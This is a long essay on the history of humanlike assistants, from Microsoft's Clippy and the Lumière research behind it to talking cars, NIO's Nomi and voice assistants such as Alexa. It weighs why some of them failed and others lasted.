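Microsoft Office had become hard to use because it did so much. In Hardcore Software's _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls customers writing in to ask for features that the product already had. Most people got things done by asking the one colleague who had mastered the software, whom Sinofsky's team called the guru. The Office Assistant, which arrived with Office 97, was an attempt to build the guru's help into the program. Its default character was Clippit, a paperclip with eyes and eyebrows that became known as Clippy.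 Users could replace it with a dog, a cat, an Einstein lookalike called Genius or a plain Office logo, among others.

The Assistant had three parts. The first answered typed questions, so someone who asked how to print sideways would get help with the "landscape" setting without having to know that word. The second watched what people did and guessed where they were stuck. The third was the animated character, which Microsoft hoped would make a frustrating tool feel friendlier. The team also decided that the character should deliver routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file. Sinofsky calls the character the biggest and riskiest bet of all.

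That last decision meant that people who never wanted help still had to deal with the paperclip, because they couldn't ignore a question about whether to save their work the way they could ignore a help menu.

Microsoft had already shipped the question-answering part in Office 95 as the "Answer Wizard", with no character attached. Sinofsky remembers it working well without disturbing the rest of the product. When it reappeared with a face, Salon (1997) still granted that it could offer decent help if people phrased their questions properly, but also quoted a user who said that having the "winking, grinning, boinking thing" on the screen was "like a slap in the face". People evidently didn't object much to the help itself, which leaves the character and the interruptions as possible causes.

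### Tests, mockery and a clown

Gates had told the Consumer Electronics Show in 1995 that "the coming revolution in computing is social", but in private he made fun of the Assistant. According to Sinofsky, he would act out a user trying to make a chart by clicking "clown next, next, clown next" until he just wanted the clown out of the way. He did this so often that programmers named the feature "tfc" in the code, after his phrase "the fucking clown". A former colleague says the letters officially stood for "The Friendly Character".

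The team went ahead partly because of its user tests. From early 1994 it did more usability research on the Assistant than it had on any earlier feature, and it repeated tests in Japan and Europe. Sinofsky insists that test participants often praised the Assistant, though he admits that everybody says this about a failed feature. Another former Microsoft employee remembered focus groups in which most of the women thought the characters were too male and were leering at them. They could both be right, since the team tested many characters on many groups.

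Technically skilled people were hostile from the start. Some wanted to turn the Assistant off immediately, and others said it wasn't for them but might help somebody else. The team let them turn it off, a decision Sinofsky describes as very difficult.

Tests like these show only how people react to a character they have just met, but people who bought Office would keep seeing the paperclip for years. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, by historians of computing, repeats a remark by the Microsoft engineer Chris Pratley that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use. It adds that even beginners found the same cheerful suggestion obnoxious after a few repetitions. Shneiderman told *Forbes* something very similar about chatty bank machines.

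### When is it worth interrupting someone?

The guessing part came from Microsoft's research laboratory, where Eric Horvitz's group had been working since 1993 on a prototype called Lumière. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1998, describes how the prototype worked.

The group first tested whether human experts could do the job. Excel experts in a separate room watched beginners' screens and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The beginners thought the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a beginner was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice also did more harm than the researchers expected. Beginners tried out the feature it mentioned, which convinced the experts that they had guessed correctly, so they sent more advice like it. With practice, the experts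 learned to give less advice and to phrase it conditionally.

Lumière made its guesses using Bayesian reasoning, which starts with an estimate of how likely something is and revises it as evidence comes in. The evidence included users searching through several menus, undoing a recent action, and pausing after a burst of activity.

As a made-up example, suppose an Excel user wants help at one moment in ten. When they want help, they search the menus and then pause 60% of the time. When they don't, they do this only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, the user wants help in 100, and searches and pauses in 60 of those. They also do so in 45 of the other 900. So when the user searches the menus and pauses, the chance that they want help is 60 out of 105, or about 57%.

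The program still has to decide whether 57% is high enough to justify interrupting. In the prototype, users could set the threshold themselves with a slider that Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, calls a "volume control", running from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The group also experimented with calculating the threshold from costs and benefits. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, sets out the calculation for a later program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. He gives a separate value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the user wants the help and whether the program offers it. The rule that follows is to offer help when

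*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

where *p* is the probability that the user wants help, *B* is how much better off they are for getting help they want, and *C* is how much worse off they are for an interruption they don't want.

If *B* is 6 and *C* is 9, the threshold is 9/15, or 60%, so the program shouldn't offer advice at 57%. But suppose the advice comes in a small window that users can ignore, which lowers *C* to 3. The threshold drops to 3/9, or about 33%, so 57% is now enough. Lumière used such a window. It didn't take over the keyboard, and if nobody touched it, it disappeared with the words "Sorry for the Bother".

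The calculation also shows why it is slightly misleading to ask whether the character or its behaviour was at fault. An animated paperclip catches the eye and people have to click it away, which makes every wrong guess more annoying. It therefore has to be right most of the time, whereas a plain text tip can be wrong fairly often before anyone minds.

### What Microsoft left out

Microsoft shipped only some of this. Horvitz and colleagues report that the Office Assistant kept no lasting profile of the user and made no adjustment for skill. It used only a few recent actions, each taken separately, whereas Lumière had used patterns over time. When a user typed a question, it didn't take their recent actions into account. Most importantly, Microsoft dropped the part that calculated whether to offer help unasked, and the Bayesian guesses appeared only when a user asked for help.

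People remember Clippy for offering help unasked. Horvitz says the Office team had added fairly simple rules that made the character appear with tips. When his group heard of the plan, they worried that this would distract people.

The most notorious rule applied when somebody opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The Assistant then said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Sinofsky calls this "really the mistake". Anyone who accepted got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

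The Lumière paper distinguishes a user's goal from what they need to reach it, and the letter rule fails to separate them. Somebody who types "Dear Sarah" is almost certainly writing a letter, so the guess about the goal was very good. But hardly anybody who has got that far needs help. In the formula, *p* was tiny, and Microsoft had designed the rule so that a wrong guess was disruptive.

Sinofsky and Horvitz disagree about who was to blame. Sinofsky thinks the artificial intelligence couldn't handle the number of commands in Office and the possible decisions at any moment. It hurt him when a Microsoft researcher who had contributed the Bayesian technology told *The Economist* that Office hadn't used enough of it. The evidence favours Horvitz on the narrow point of how much Office used. The Lumière paper, published when Office 97 was still recent, already said that the calculation for unprompted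 help had been left out, so the pop-ups can't have been failures of that method. The paper's date also shows that Horvitz didn't invent this as an excuse after Clippy became a joke.

Sinofsky may still be right that the full version would have disappointed people. Human experts had struggled to guess what Excel users wanted, and a 1997 program was unlikely to do better. But the full version would probably have interrupted less often, so people might have disliked it less.

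Trower uses Nass and Reeves's rules to explain the characters' failure, concluding that Microsoft had created "social misfits". Clippy appeared uninvited and kept coming back after people dismissed it. Most of the characters did a little dance when somebody saved a file, even though the user had clicked on the menu, not on them. Genius sneezed when asked to leave. Trower asks readers to imagine a human assistant who behaved like this.

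Horvitz and Trower both blame behaviour, but they would fix it differently. Horvitz's remedy is better timing and easier dismissal, which would work just as well without a character on the screen. Trower's is a character with better manners. Nass's comment about atrocious first versions, like Trower's remedy, implies that characters are worth trying again. All three men had spent years on research or products of this kind, so when they blame the execution, they place little of the blame on their own ideas.

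### Swartz's thesis and a test with a competent assistant

The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen helpers for his undergraduate thesis. He wanted to find out whether Clippy had failed in concept or in implementation, and concluded that it had failed in both. He thought such helpers should leave people feeling in control and follow human etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. He considered Clippy's offer to help write letters its main fault. He also found that some users thought Clippy was helpful and even entertaining.

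The experiment in Swartz's thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, gives some support to both sides. According to the abstract, it mattered whether the helper appeared as a character and how it behaved, such as whether it told jokes or followed social etiquette. What the system called the helper and what users privately took it to be also made a difference. These factors affected one another, so the thesis doesn't identify a single cause.

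In interviews from Swartz's thesis, quoted in *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009), beginners were unsure what the Assistant was supposed to do, although it existed mainly for them. More experienced users blamed it for things it hadn't done, such as Word's automatic formatting. Swartz suggests that they were so used to software behaving like a tool that they attributed anything it did on its own to the character. Neither Shneiderman nor Nass had emphasised this risk of humanlike design, that users can blame the character for whatever else annoys them about the program.

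If interruptions were the trouble, a helper that interrupted only with useful suggestions should have done better. Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko tested this in *Be Quiet?* at Georgia Tech, with 49 students and a text editor that was new to them all. The editor had no menus and didn't respond to the mouse, so every command required a key combination. Some students had a printed list of commands, others had a talking 3D face that answered their spoken questions, and the rest had the same face but also got suggestions from it without asking.

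A hidden experimenter chose what the face said, so its competence was never in doubt. The face could suggest each command unprompted only once, and only if the student hadn't already used it or asked about it. It made these suggestions when a student was doing something the slow way, or when the next step was obvious, such as pasting text they had just copied.

The students who got unprompted suggestions took an average of 874 seconds to finish, compared with 869 for those whose face only answered questions and 805 for those with the printed list. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Students in both groups with a face, including those it had interrupted, felt strongly that its help was valuable.

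This is fairly good evidence that people don't automatically resent unprompted help from an assistant with a face. The result is also rather discouraging for companies that want to sell such assistants, because a flawless one controlled by a human operator did no better than a few sheets of paper. The students spent only about fifteen minutes editing, with software they had never used before, and Clippy's early tests had also gone well under similar conditions.

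### Microsoft advertises Clippy's absence

By the end of the 1990s Clippy was a standing joke. Sinofsky recalls switching on a hotel television and hearing the comedian Conan O'Brien mock it in his opening monologue, to cheers from the audience.

Microsoft joined in the mockery of Clippy. In April 2001 the company announced that Office XP, due out on 31 May, would come with Clippy turned off, though users could turn it back on (Microsoft, 2001). A product manager, Lisa Gurry, said the new version was "so easy to use that Clippy is no longer necessary, or useful". She joked that Clippy was "quite down in the dumps" and had started a campaign to get its old job back. The comedian Gilbert Gottfried voiced Clippy in a series of web advertisements. A photograph in *Microsoft Revived and Killed Clippy* (Newcomb, 2019) shows Gates and Jeff Bezos of Amazon saying goodbye to it at the launch.

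In the terms used earlier, Microsoft *reduced* the Assistant in 2001, kept it as an option in Office 2003, and *removed* it in Office 2007. Julie Larson-Green, a Microsoft executive, has said that she removed it and that Microsoft was "just ahead" of its time. Office Watch's *Microsoft revises Clippy history* calls this defence "complete nonsense" and says that anyone who used Office 97 knows better.

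Gurry's explanation sounds like marketing, but Sinofsky's version is harder to dismiss. He came to think the real change was generational. People who grew up with a computer didn't need a friendly character to reassure them, and they used the more elaborate features more readily than their parents did. Familiarity was also the explanation that best fitted the cash machines. It doesn't fit the timing perfectly here, since plenty of people hated Clippy in 1997.

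Microsoft's other characters lasted a little longer. Late in 2001, the year it switched Clippy off, the company brought back Rover, the dog from Microsoft Bob, as the search assistant in Windows XP. So it hadn't concluded that all cartoon helpers were a mistake. It removed Rover in the next version, Windows Vista.

### What did bundling hide?

Customers had to choose Bob, and so few did that Microsoft discontinued it within a year. Clippy came with Office, which protected it from being rejected in the same way but also makes its popularity very hard to judge. Office sales can't show whether anybody liked the paperclip, and the scale of the hatred is difficult to interpret because so many people met a character they hadn't asked for.

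A story from a former member of the Office team, in the comments on Hardcore Software, shows another effect of bundling. While planning the next version, he visited an investment bank in San Francisco. Its chief information officer was furious about Clippy, which he thought was useless and made every computer more expensive because it needed more powerful hardware. The support staff on the same floor all had the Assistant running. They had replaced the paperclip with the cat, the dolphin or the robot, and they told the visitor that it made their computers friendlier and more fun.

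The story is weak evidence, because it concerns one bank and was told some twenty years later by a man who had helped build the feature. But it fits with Swartz's finding that some people enjoyed Clippy, and with Trower's that a minority liked Bob. It also suggests that buyers' opinions were a poor guide to what users thought. The man who decided what the bank bought disliked the Assistant, while the people who liked it had no say. Sinofsky noticed something similar about expert users, who acted as gatekeepers for everyone else. A humanlike feature in business software can therefore disappear even when a fair number of its users like it.

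Because Clippy was bundled with Office, switching to a competitor without an animated assistant meant leaving Office, and none of these accounts describes customers doing that. Sinofsky does mention that existing customers could always keep the version they had. Office XP's main competitor may therefore have been Office 97, and telling people that the new version had no Clippy would have given them a small reason to pay for an upgrade. This is an inference from the advertising, but it would explain why Microsoft boasted about removing something it had spent years building.

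Affection for Clippy came later. Sinofsky spent years answering students' sarcastic questions about it on recruiting trips, until around 2002 or 2003 some began telling him that they missed it. Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2020) collected 1,148 examples of Clippy memes from five websites for *Intelligent Failures*. They found that the humour often relied on Clippy being too clever in one way and hopeless in another, particularly at dealing with people, and they suggest that this failure to know its limits gave Clippy character. People could evidently enjoy joking about that character without wanting it in their office software.

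### Was it only Microsoft?

Microsoft Agent offers a partial test of whether the character or its behaviour was at fault. Trower led the work on this system, which let any developer put a Bob-like character into a program or website, so other companies could design characters without Clippy's habits. Technologizer reports that it never really caught on. One of the few characters to use it was BonziBuddy, a talking ape that came with advertising software and had an even worse reputation than Bob. Microsoft ended official support for Agent in Windows 7. The test is only partial because Agent also came from Microsoft, and developers may have stayed away once Clippy had made characters embarrassing.

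Other companies also tried characters on the web. The search site Ask Jeeves had a cartoon butler from the 1990s until 2006, when it dropped him and renamed itself Ask.com. The newsreader Ananova and Anna, the animated adviser on IKEA's website, have also gone. These cases make it unlikely that the trouble was peculiar to Microsoft, but a character can disappear in a rebranding or a redesign without having annoyed anybody. The butler, who stood beside a search box and waited for a question, also lasted most of a decade, longer than Clippy appeared by default in Office.

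Microsoft has tried again with the voice assistant Cortana and then with Mico, a character for its Copilot chatbot. But the first successor to Bob that Technologizer noticed, in 2010, was Siri, then a new iPhone app from another company. Like Bob, Siri put its answers in conversational speech balloons, but it had no cartoon character.

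## Why did cars stop talking, and why did they start again?

In the early 1980s, long before phones talked, Nissan and Chrysler sold cars that spoke their warnings aloud, without showing a face. In 1993 Shneiderman wrote that speech in "talking cars and vending machines" had not flourished. Speech added little to vending machines because customers could already see what was for sale. In cars, it later proved useful for something other than warnings.

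### Six messages on a tiny record

Nissan, then selling cars in America as Datsun, used a recorded human voice. Jalopnik's *1982 Datsun Voice Warning Box Used Tiny Phonograph Record* describes a box from under the dashboard of a Datsun 810 Maxima that held a shock-resistant record player. The three-inch plastic record had six parallel grooves, one for each message, and a circuit dropped the stylus into the right one. The messages covered an open left door, an open right door, the parking brake, low fuel, keys left in the ignition and lights left on. Nissan also offered the system on its 280ZX sports car.

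The 1982 Maxima also had a dashboard switch to turn the voice off. According to an owner, 81Max (2009), in *1st 2nd gen audible warning box*, the previous year's car had no such switch but played only one message, "Please turn off the lights". If the owner is right, Nissan added the switch at about the time it added more messages.

Chrysler introduced its Electronic Voice Alert, or EVA, on its 1983 models, with a synthesised male voice. The company's electronics team in Huntsville, Alabama, built it around the same Texas Instruments speech chips as the Speak & Spell toy, according to Mopar Insiders' *Electronic Voice Alert (EVA)*. The chips used linear predictive coding, which stores a compact description of each sound, such as its pitch and loudness, and rebuilds the speech from that. A small memory could hold quite a few phrases this way, though they sounded robotic. EVA began with 11 messages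 and later had 24, according to Jalopnik's *The '80s Car Feature That Would Fit Perfectly In The AI Hellscape* (2026), and Chrysler put it in models including the New Yorker, the LeBaron and the Laser.

### Was it the voice or the nagging?

In December 1982 The Christian Science Monitor's road test *Chrysler's 'voice' is fun -- until it starts nagging* called EVA "just plain fun" on the first ride but complained that it nagged. The reviewer thought the reminders about the parking brake and seat belt were sensible, but EVA talked over the radio, so a driver could miss the weather forecast. It said "thank you" when the driver obeyed, and a driver who had done everything properly still heard "All monitored systems are functioning" while pulling away.

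Chrysler's engineers had already provided a way to silence the voice. Owners could turn a screw in a module under the dashboard, although the company recommended having a dealer do it. A plain tone then replaced the spoken reminders about belts and headlamps, which suggests the engineers thought the speech was the main irritant. Some of the reviewer's complaints were about the voice, such as the way it interrupted the radio, but others were about messages that nobody needed in any form.

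US law required some of the warnings that talking cars gave. In October 1980 Mitsubishi asked the US road safety regulator whether a voice repeating "please fasten seat belt" every two or three seconds would satisfy the law. Berndt (1981) replied in *FMVSS Interpretation* that it would, as long as the seat-belt warning lasted between four and eight seconds. Berndt added that the buzzer or chime carmakers fitted for the required warnings could also be used for others, such as headlamp warnings. A carmaker that dropped speech therefore still needed an audible warning, but it could use one chime in place of several spoken messages.

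Mitsubishi's letter also mentions a problem that chimes don't have. Cutting off the voice as soon as the driver obeyed would leave an "unpleasant impression", so the company wanted it to finish its sentence, which meant drivers had to keep listening to an order they had already followed. This is an example of Nass and Reeves's point that people expect manners from anything that talks.

Owners' recollections are mixed. Cray54 (2004), in *who has talking lady*, had an old Maxima whose voice still worked, but had replaced the key-in-ignition message with a chime because it was "wicked annoying". Another owner in the same discussion had heard that the voice was called Maxine and thought it was very nice, except in cold weather, when it sounded warped. In *Nissan Voice Warning System*, MinisterofDOOM writes that every Datsun owner he had known with the feature eventually wired in a way to silence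 it. A commenter on The Autopian's *A Tale of Two Car Voices* remembers that the "door ajar" voice annoyed the family when they test-drove a Chrysler, which they didn't buy.

These memories come from car enthusiasts, some of whom had kept their cars for twenty years, so they can't show what share of buyers disliked the voice. Cray54's account of the rewiring is the most useful because it separates the two complaints. Cray54 couldn't stand hearing the key warning spoken, but didn't mind a talking car or a key warning in another form.

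Unlike a chime, a spoken warning tells the driver what is wrong, so the driver doesn't have to look for a warning light or work it out. But an owner who often leaves the lights on soon learns what the chime means. Most of the messages also came when the car was standing still or barely moving, with a door open or the brake on, so the driver could easily look. The exceptions, low fuel and falling oil pressure, were rare.

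Carmakers dropped the voices gradually. Nissan removed its system from the 300ZX for the 1987 model year, while Chrysler was still improving EVA. According to Hagerty's *Which talking car from the 1980s left the strongest impression?*, Chrysler arguably perfected the gimmick with that year's New Yorker. In 1989 Volkswagen ran a Jetta advertisement that made fun of cars with voice boxes, treating the lack of a voice as a selling point, as Microsoft later did with the lack of Clippy. Volkswagen's own luxury division, Audi, was selling talking cars at the time, according to Classic Cars Today Online's *If your car had a "door ajar" voice reminder in the 1980s*.

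### Why navigation kept its voice

Spoken directions had none of these weaknesses. Drivers need to watch the road, so looking at a map is dangerous. A chime can't replace spoken directions because it can't indicate which way to turn or which exit to take. Each instruction is new, so drivers don't learn to do without it the way they do with a spoken door warning. Drivers also request directions by entering a destination, whereas nobody asked EVA to confirm that everything was working.

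Jonsson and Dahlbäck (2011), in *I can't Hear You?*, cite industry figures showing that the number of people using navigation systems doubled between 2006 and 2009, to around half of all drivers. The systems gave directions by speech, alone or with graphics. In 1997, Shneiderman had accepted speech for certain niches, including driving, which is a very large one.

### Did German drivers reject a woman's voice?

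In the best-known story about navigation voices, as Nass tells it in *Synthesize This*, BMW launched a highly accurate system in Germany with a female computer voice, and "a large number of drivers" demanded a product recall because they didn't trust directions from a woman. BMW switched to a male voice.

Nass wrote that drivers *demanded* a recall, but retellings say that one took place. Times Higher Education's *Bypassing qwerty, PC gets flirty* (2006), a review of a book by Nass and Scott Brave, says BMW "had to recall all cars" with the system. Cafébabel's *GPS* places the episode at the end of the 1990s and says BMW recalled the navigation devices. It also quotes Nass as saying that callers to a complaints line were unmoved when told that all the designers were men. An earlier article, quoted in the blog post *Affective computing* (2004), says an unnamed "German carmaker" recalled a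 car, and it also discusses Nass's work.

The story seems to rest on Nass's word alone. He was in a good position to know, since he gave BMW design advice through a consulting firm and worked on the voice of its 5 Series. But the story also illustrated his own theory perfectly, and his essay gives no date, number of complaints or recall notice. It is reasonable to believe that some drivers complained and that BMW changed the voice, but the recall is much more doubtful.

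Even if the story is entirely true, it is weak evidence about German drivers in general. Cafébabel reports a survey for the German technology association Bitkom in which 46% of navigation users preferred a female voice and only 9% insisted on a male one. But the survey came years after the supposed complaints, and people may have got used to female voices by then. In America, an essayist wrote in *My hubby opts for a dame in the dashboard* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2003) that her husband ignored her directions but promptly made a U-turn when the rental car's breathy female voice told him to.

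To test whether a voice's gender affected driving, Jonsson and Dahlbäck had 40 students in Oxford drive a simulated route with directions from either a man's or a woman's voice. The 26 native English speakers followed about as many instructions with either voice, averaging 19 with the man's and 17 with the woman's. The other 14 students averaged 18 with the woman's voice and fewer than 7 with the man's. But that second result comes from only about seven people per voice, and because the study used a single recording of each voice, it can't show whether gender or something else about the speaker made the difference. Young students in Oxford are also not very representative of BMW buyers in the 1990s.

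BMW responded to the complaints by changing the voice's character rather than removing the voice. Nass's team considered making it a chauffeur, a "golf buddy" or a demanding employer, and decided that it shouldn't be the car itself, like KITT in the television series *Knight Rider*. They settled on a co-pilot who was competent, fairly friendly and not at all dominant. The co-pilot spoke in short statements and never said "I", because the driver was supposed to feel in charge. Citibank had done the reverse with its cash machines, which said "I" but had no character.

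The team also tested what a voice system should say when it fails to understand. People liked a system that blamed itself but thought it was stupid, and they hated one that blamed them. BMW chose wording that blamed nobody: "That was not understood; please repeat." In another of Nass's experiments, described by Times Higher Education, drivers had less than half as many accidents on average when the voice's mood matched their own. So manner can matter a good deal even in a voice meant only to inform, which supports Nass's case, although here it worked by making the character less noticeable.

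### A face on the dashboard

Voice recognition in cars created new problems. In the market researcher J.D. Power's 2014 study of new cars, almost one in five reported problems involved audio, communication, entertainment or navigation, and voice recognition accounted for 32% of those, according to Insurance Journal (2014). That is roughly 6% of all reported problems. The same article included a forecast that dashboards would start conversations within a few years.

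The Chinese electric carmaker NIO began developing a voice assistant called Nomi in 2015 and introduced it in 2018. Nomi has an optional head, a small ball with a screen for a face, which sits on the dashboard and turns towards whoever is speaking. In *Adding the human touch* (Butcher, 2020), NIO's Ted Li explains that the company's founder, William Li, didn't see why people should have to "shout into thin air" at a car that was meant to be a companion. Two motors move the head, and the designers borrowed from film animation to make its movements look driven by emotion.

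At first the team planned for Nomi to gesture and make sounds without speaking, because they feared that a head that both moved and talked would alarm people. They dropped this plan because without speech Nomi would be "just a cute device that didn't add much value". Li told Just Auto that many people in the industry also feared that a moving object would distract drivers. He answered that people take in natural movements quickly, but he cited no test of this. Like EVA before it, Nomi also gives spoken warnings, such as "please watch out and grab your steering wheel". This is a better use of speech than a message about a door, because the driver may need to act at once without looking down.

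Every NIO has the voice, but the head costs an extra 4,900 yuan (about $700), according to *Nomi GPT* (Andrews, 2024). This makes Nomi a better test of demand for a face than Clippy, which was bundled. NIO's *The History Behind NOMI* (2021) says that "most of our users choose" to have Nomi. If that's accurate, it is some of the best evidence in the record that people will pay for a character. But the company gives no percentage, and buyers choose the head before they have lived with it, when its novelty is greatest.

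NIO's *NOMI Achieves over 200 Million Human Interactions* (2021) reports that Nomi had held 209.5 million conversations by May 2021, and that the most common requests were for music, navigation and phone calls. It had told about 1.35 million jokes, or one for every 155 conversations. People mostly gave it orders, much as Bank of America's customers use Erica to check a balance. They may still have cared about the character, since somebody can enjoy being looked at while asking for a song.

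In April 2024 NIO added a language model to NOMI, its in-car assistant. Andrews reports that the new version in China remembers recent conversations and the user's family, friends and preferences, and has an "emotion engine" meant to give it a personality that develops with its owner. NIO also brought the technology to its European cars through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, according to Electric Cars Report's *NIO adds automotive grade GPT to NOMI in-car assistant with Microsoft Azure* (2024). One practical use there is answering drivers' questions about the car. The software finds the relevant passage in the manual and turns it into a short spoken answer. Olga Khryapchenkova, quoted by NIO, says that people can't read a complicated manual properly while driving.

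The language model thus improved both the information a car's voice could give and the company it could provide. A voice meant to inform is useful only when it tells drivers something new, because otherwise they would rather hear the radio. A character meant to provide company can be worth having even when it has nothing useful to say, particularly for someone alone on a long drive. EVA said "thank you" like a companion, but it couldn't hold a conversation, so it interrupted drivers without keeping them company.

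Andrews had used both Nomi and Xiao P, the assistant made by NIO's rival XPeng. He thought that Xiao P worked better, but that Nomi was the most fun because NIO had given it a personality.

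## Did voice assistants prove the sceptics wrong?

Car makers found one job that a voice did better than a chime or a screen, but voice assistants tested a much bigger claim, that people would talk to machines about almost anything. Ben Shneiderman had offered to bet against that claim in his 1998 interview with Shook, staking 1% of his net worth against 1% of Bill Gates's "over what the future holds for speech interaction". Gates was then the richest man in the world, so Shneiderman could have won far more than he stood to lose.

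The offer had no deadline and no definition of winning, but both men had said enough elsewhere to settle it roughly. In a 1995 passage reproduced by Elon University, Gates expected computers to be able to decipher an arbitrary spoken sentence within ten years. Schreiber's *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* (2006) reports that in October 1997 he said speech would become a standard part of the interface over the following ten years. Most people were still typing when that deadline passed, so Gates would have lost a ten-year bet. Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) noted that he was still making the prediction "without much to show for it".

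Shneiderman's own forecast was riskier because it had no time limit. He allowed that speech would have practical uses, such as dictation and the telephone, but added, "I don't think it will ever become widely used." By 2018 people were interacting with Amazon's assistant, Alexa, roughly a billion times a week, according to Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* That is wide use by any ordinary standard, so his forecast would have held only until some time in the 2010s.

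He predicted more accurately what people would use instead. Asked to describe the computer of 2010, he imagined a thin, wireless device with no keyboard, where "you just touch the screen". Apple released the iPad that year. Touch is the purest form of direct manipulation, and people whose phones have a voice assistant still do most things on them by touch.

The sceptics were wrong about how many people would use speech, but that doesn't settle whether they were wrong about humanlike characters. Someone with flour on their hands may ask for a ten-minute timer without caring whether the assistant has a personality.

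### Wildfire and Julie

Telephone companies had tried talking assistants well before Apple did. Wildfire, which went on sale in 1994, answered a subscriber's calls, took messages and dialled numbers on spoken command. It had a woman's voice and a stock of wisecracks. The mobile operator Orange bought the company in 2000 and closed Wildfire's British service in 2005.

Amtrak's Julie lasted much longer. In 2001 the American passenger railway introduced an automated telephone agent that called itself Julie and gave callers information about trains and fares. Amtrak later gave the same name to a typed assistant on its website, and was still using it in the early 2020s. Julie is therefore one of the longest-lived corporate personas, although few people would list it among the famous ones.

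Speech had little competition on Amtrak's phone line in 2001, because callers had no screen and could otherwise only press numbers on a keypad or wait for a member of staff. Shneiderman had made an exception for the telephone, so Julie doesn't contradict his view of speech. Her name is harder to reconcile with his views, since he expected chatty characters to become irritating and Amtrak kept this one for two decades. But people ring a railway only occasionally, so perhaps they never heard her often enough to become irritated.

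### Four assistants and three characters

Siri, Cortana, Alexa and Google Assistant all talked, called themselves "I" and told jokes, but their makers gave some of them more of a character than others.

| Assistant | Launch | Name | Voice | What became of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri (Apple) | 2011 | A Scandinavian woman's name | Female in America, male in Britain; later the user's choice | Apple rebuilt it as "Siri AI" |
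| Cortana (Microsoft) | 2014 | An AI character in the *Halo* video games | Female | Microsoft ended the Windows app in 2023 |
| Alexa (Amazon) | 2014 | A woman's name | Female at first; now eight options | Amazon rebuilt it as Alexa+ |
| Google Assistant | 2016 | No human name | Female at first; later a choice of voices labelled by colour | Google is replacing it with Gemini |

Cortana had the richest backstory. Microsoft took the character from a successful series of games and hired the actor who had voiced her there. Google, by contrast, named its assistant after the company, though it employed comedy writers to give it some wit.

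The fates of Cortana and Google Assistant suggest that a human name and a backstory do not attract users. Cortana had both and Google Assistant had neither, but Google Assistant generally did better. Microsoft gave up on Cortana even though building it into Windows 10 had put it on a huge number of people's computers. Google Assistant survived until Google had a newer product to replace it.

Cortana most likely failed because it ran mainly on Windows computers. These have a keyboard, a mouse and a large screen, and are often in offices where colleagues can hear. Shneiderman's complaint that speech is slow compared with a visual display applies fully there, but much less to a kitchen speaker without a display. Microsoft also lacked a successful phone, so Cortana had few chances to be useful elsewhere. With only one failure among four products, this explanation can be no more than plausible.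 Cortana's failure does show that bundling has limits, because people who were given the assistant could go on typing.

None of the four assistants had a human face. Most devices showed a ring of light, a circle or some coloured dots, so the assistants never had the layer of humanlike design that had caused so much trouble for Clippy and Timmy.

### Timers, weather and lights

The best account of how people used Alexa is a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*. There were more than 500 million Alexa-enabled devices worldwide, and their owners mostly set alarms and checked the weather. One former senior employee recalled a worry inside Amazon that all it had to show for 10,000 hires was "a smart timer". Ars Technica's *Alexa’s survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025)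 described much the same habits.

These are modest uses, but they lasted. At a launch event in Japan in October 2026, Amazon said that Japanese customers had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, or about 27 million times a day (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). In the previous year, Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion actions on lights, air conditioners and other household devices, and customers had played over 520 million hours of music through Echo speakers. Amazon chose these figures, and they don't show whether use per household was rising or falling. But Alexa had been on sale in Japan since 2017, and nine years is too long for a novelty effect to explain that much use.

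The Japanese figures don't show that people feel any affection for Alexa. Turning off a lamp by voice takes one sentence, and the speaker has a name because it is always listening and needs a distinctive word, which engineers call a *wake word*, to detect when somebody is addressing it. "Hey Google" does the same job with the name of a company. So the name "Alexa" has survived partly because the speaker wouldn't respond without it, a reason that never applied to Tillie's name.

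### How Amazon lost billions on a popular product

The number of speakers in people's homes is also a poor guide to how much people wanted them. Amazon generally sold Echo speakers at or below what they cost to make and sometimes gave them away. Google also priced its speakers very low, and a former member of the Echo team told the Journal that colleagues joked about whether they were trying to "race Google to the bottom". Competition spread talking machines faster than demand alone would have, much as rivalry between banks had once spread mascots.

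Amazon put up with this because of an internal measure called *downstream impact*, which credited each product with what customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying it. This made sense for the Kindle e-reader, because people who buy a Kindle go on to buy e-books, but it was mostly guesswork for the Echo. Managers tended to claim the top of the estimated range, and two teams could count the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's paid membership scheme, both teams could claim part of the subscription.

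According to internal documents, Amazon's whole devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, including over $5 billion in 2018 and over $6 billion in 2019. These losses were not all Alexa's, though headlines often describe them that way. The division also made a fitness band, a gaming service and a household robot that cost more than $1 billion to develop. It also included the Kindle and Ring doorbells, which were profitable, so its unprofitable products must together have lost more than the division's total.

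Estimates of the 2022 loss vary widely. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year* (2022) repeats a report that the devices unit would lose about $10 billion, while Fortune (2024) gives a reported loss of $5 billion for the Alexa division. These figures may measure different things. Amazon's new chief executive, Andy Jassy, wanted products to make money without relying on downstream impact. The company began cutting about 10,000 jobs in late 2022, with devices among the main targets, and made further cuts in 2023. A spokesman insisted that Amazon was "as optimistic about Alexa's future today as we've ever been", according to Fortune (2022). IANS's *Amazon lays off nearly 250 employees from devices and services division* (2026) reports another round of cuts this October.

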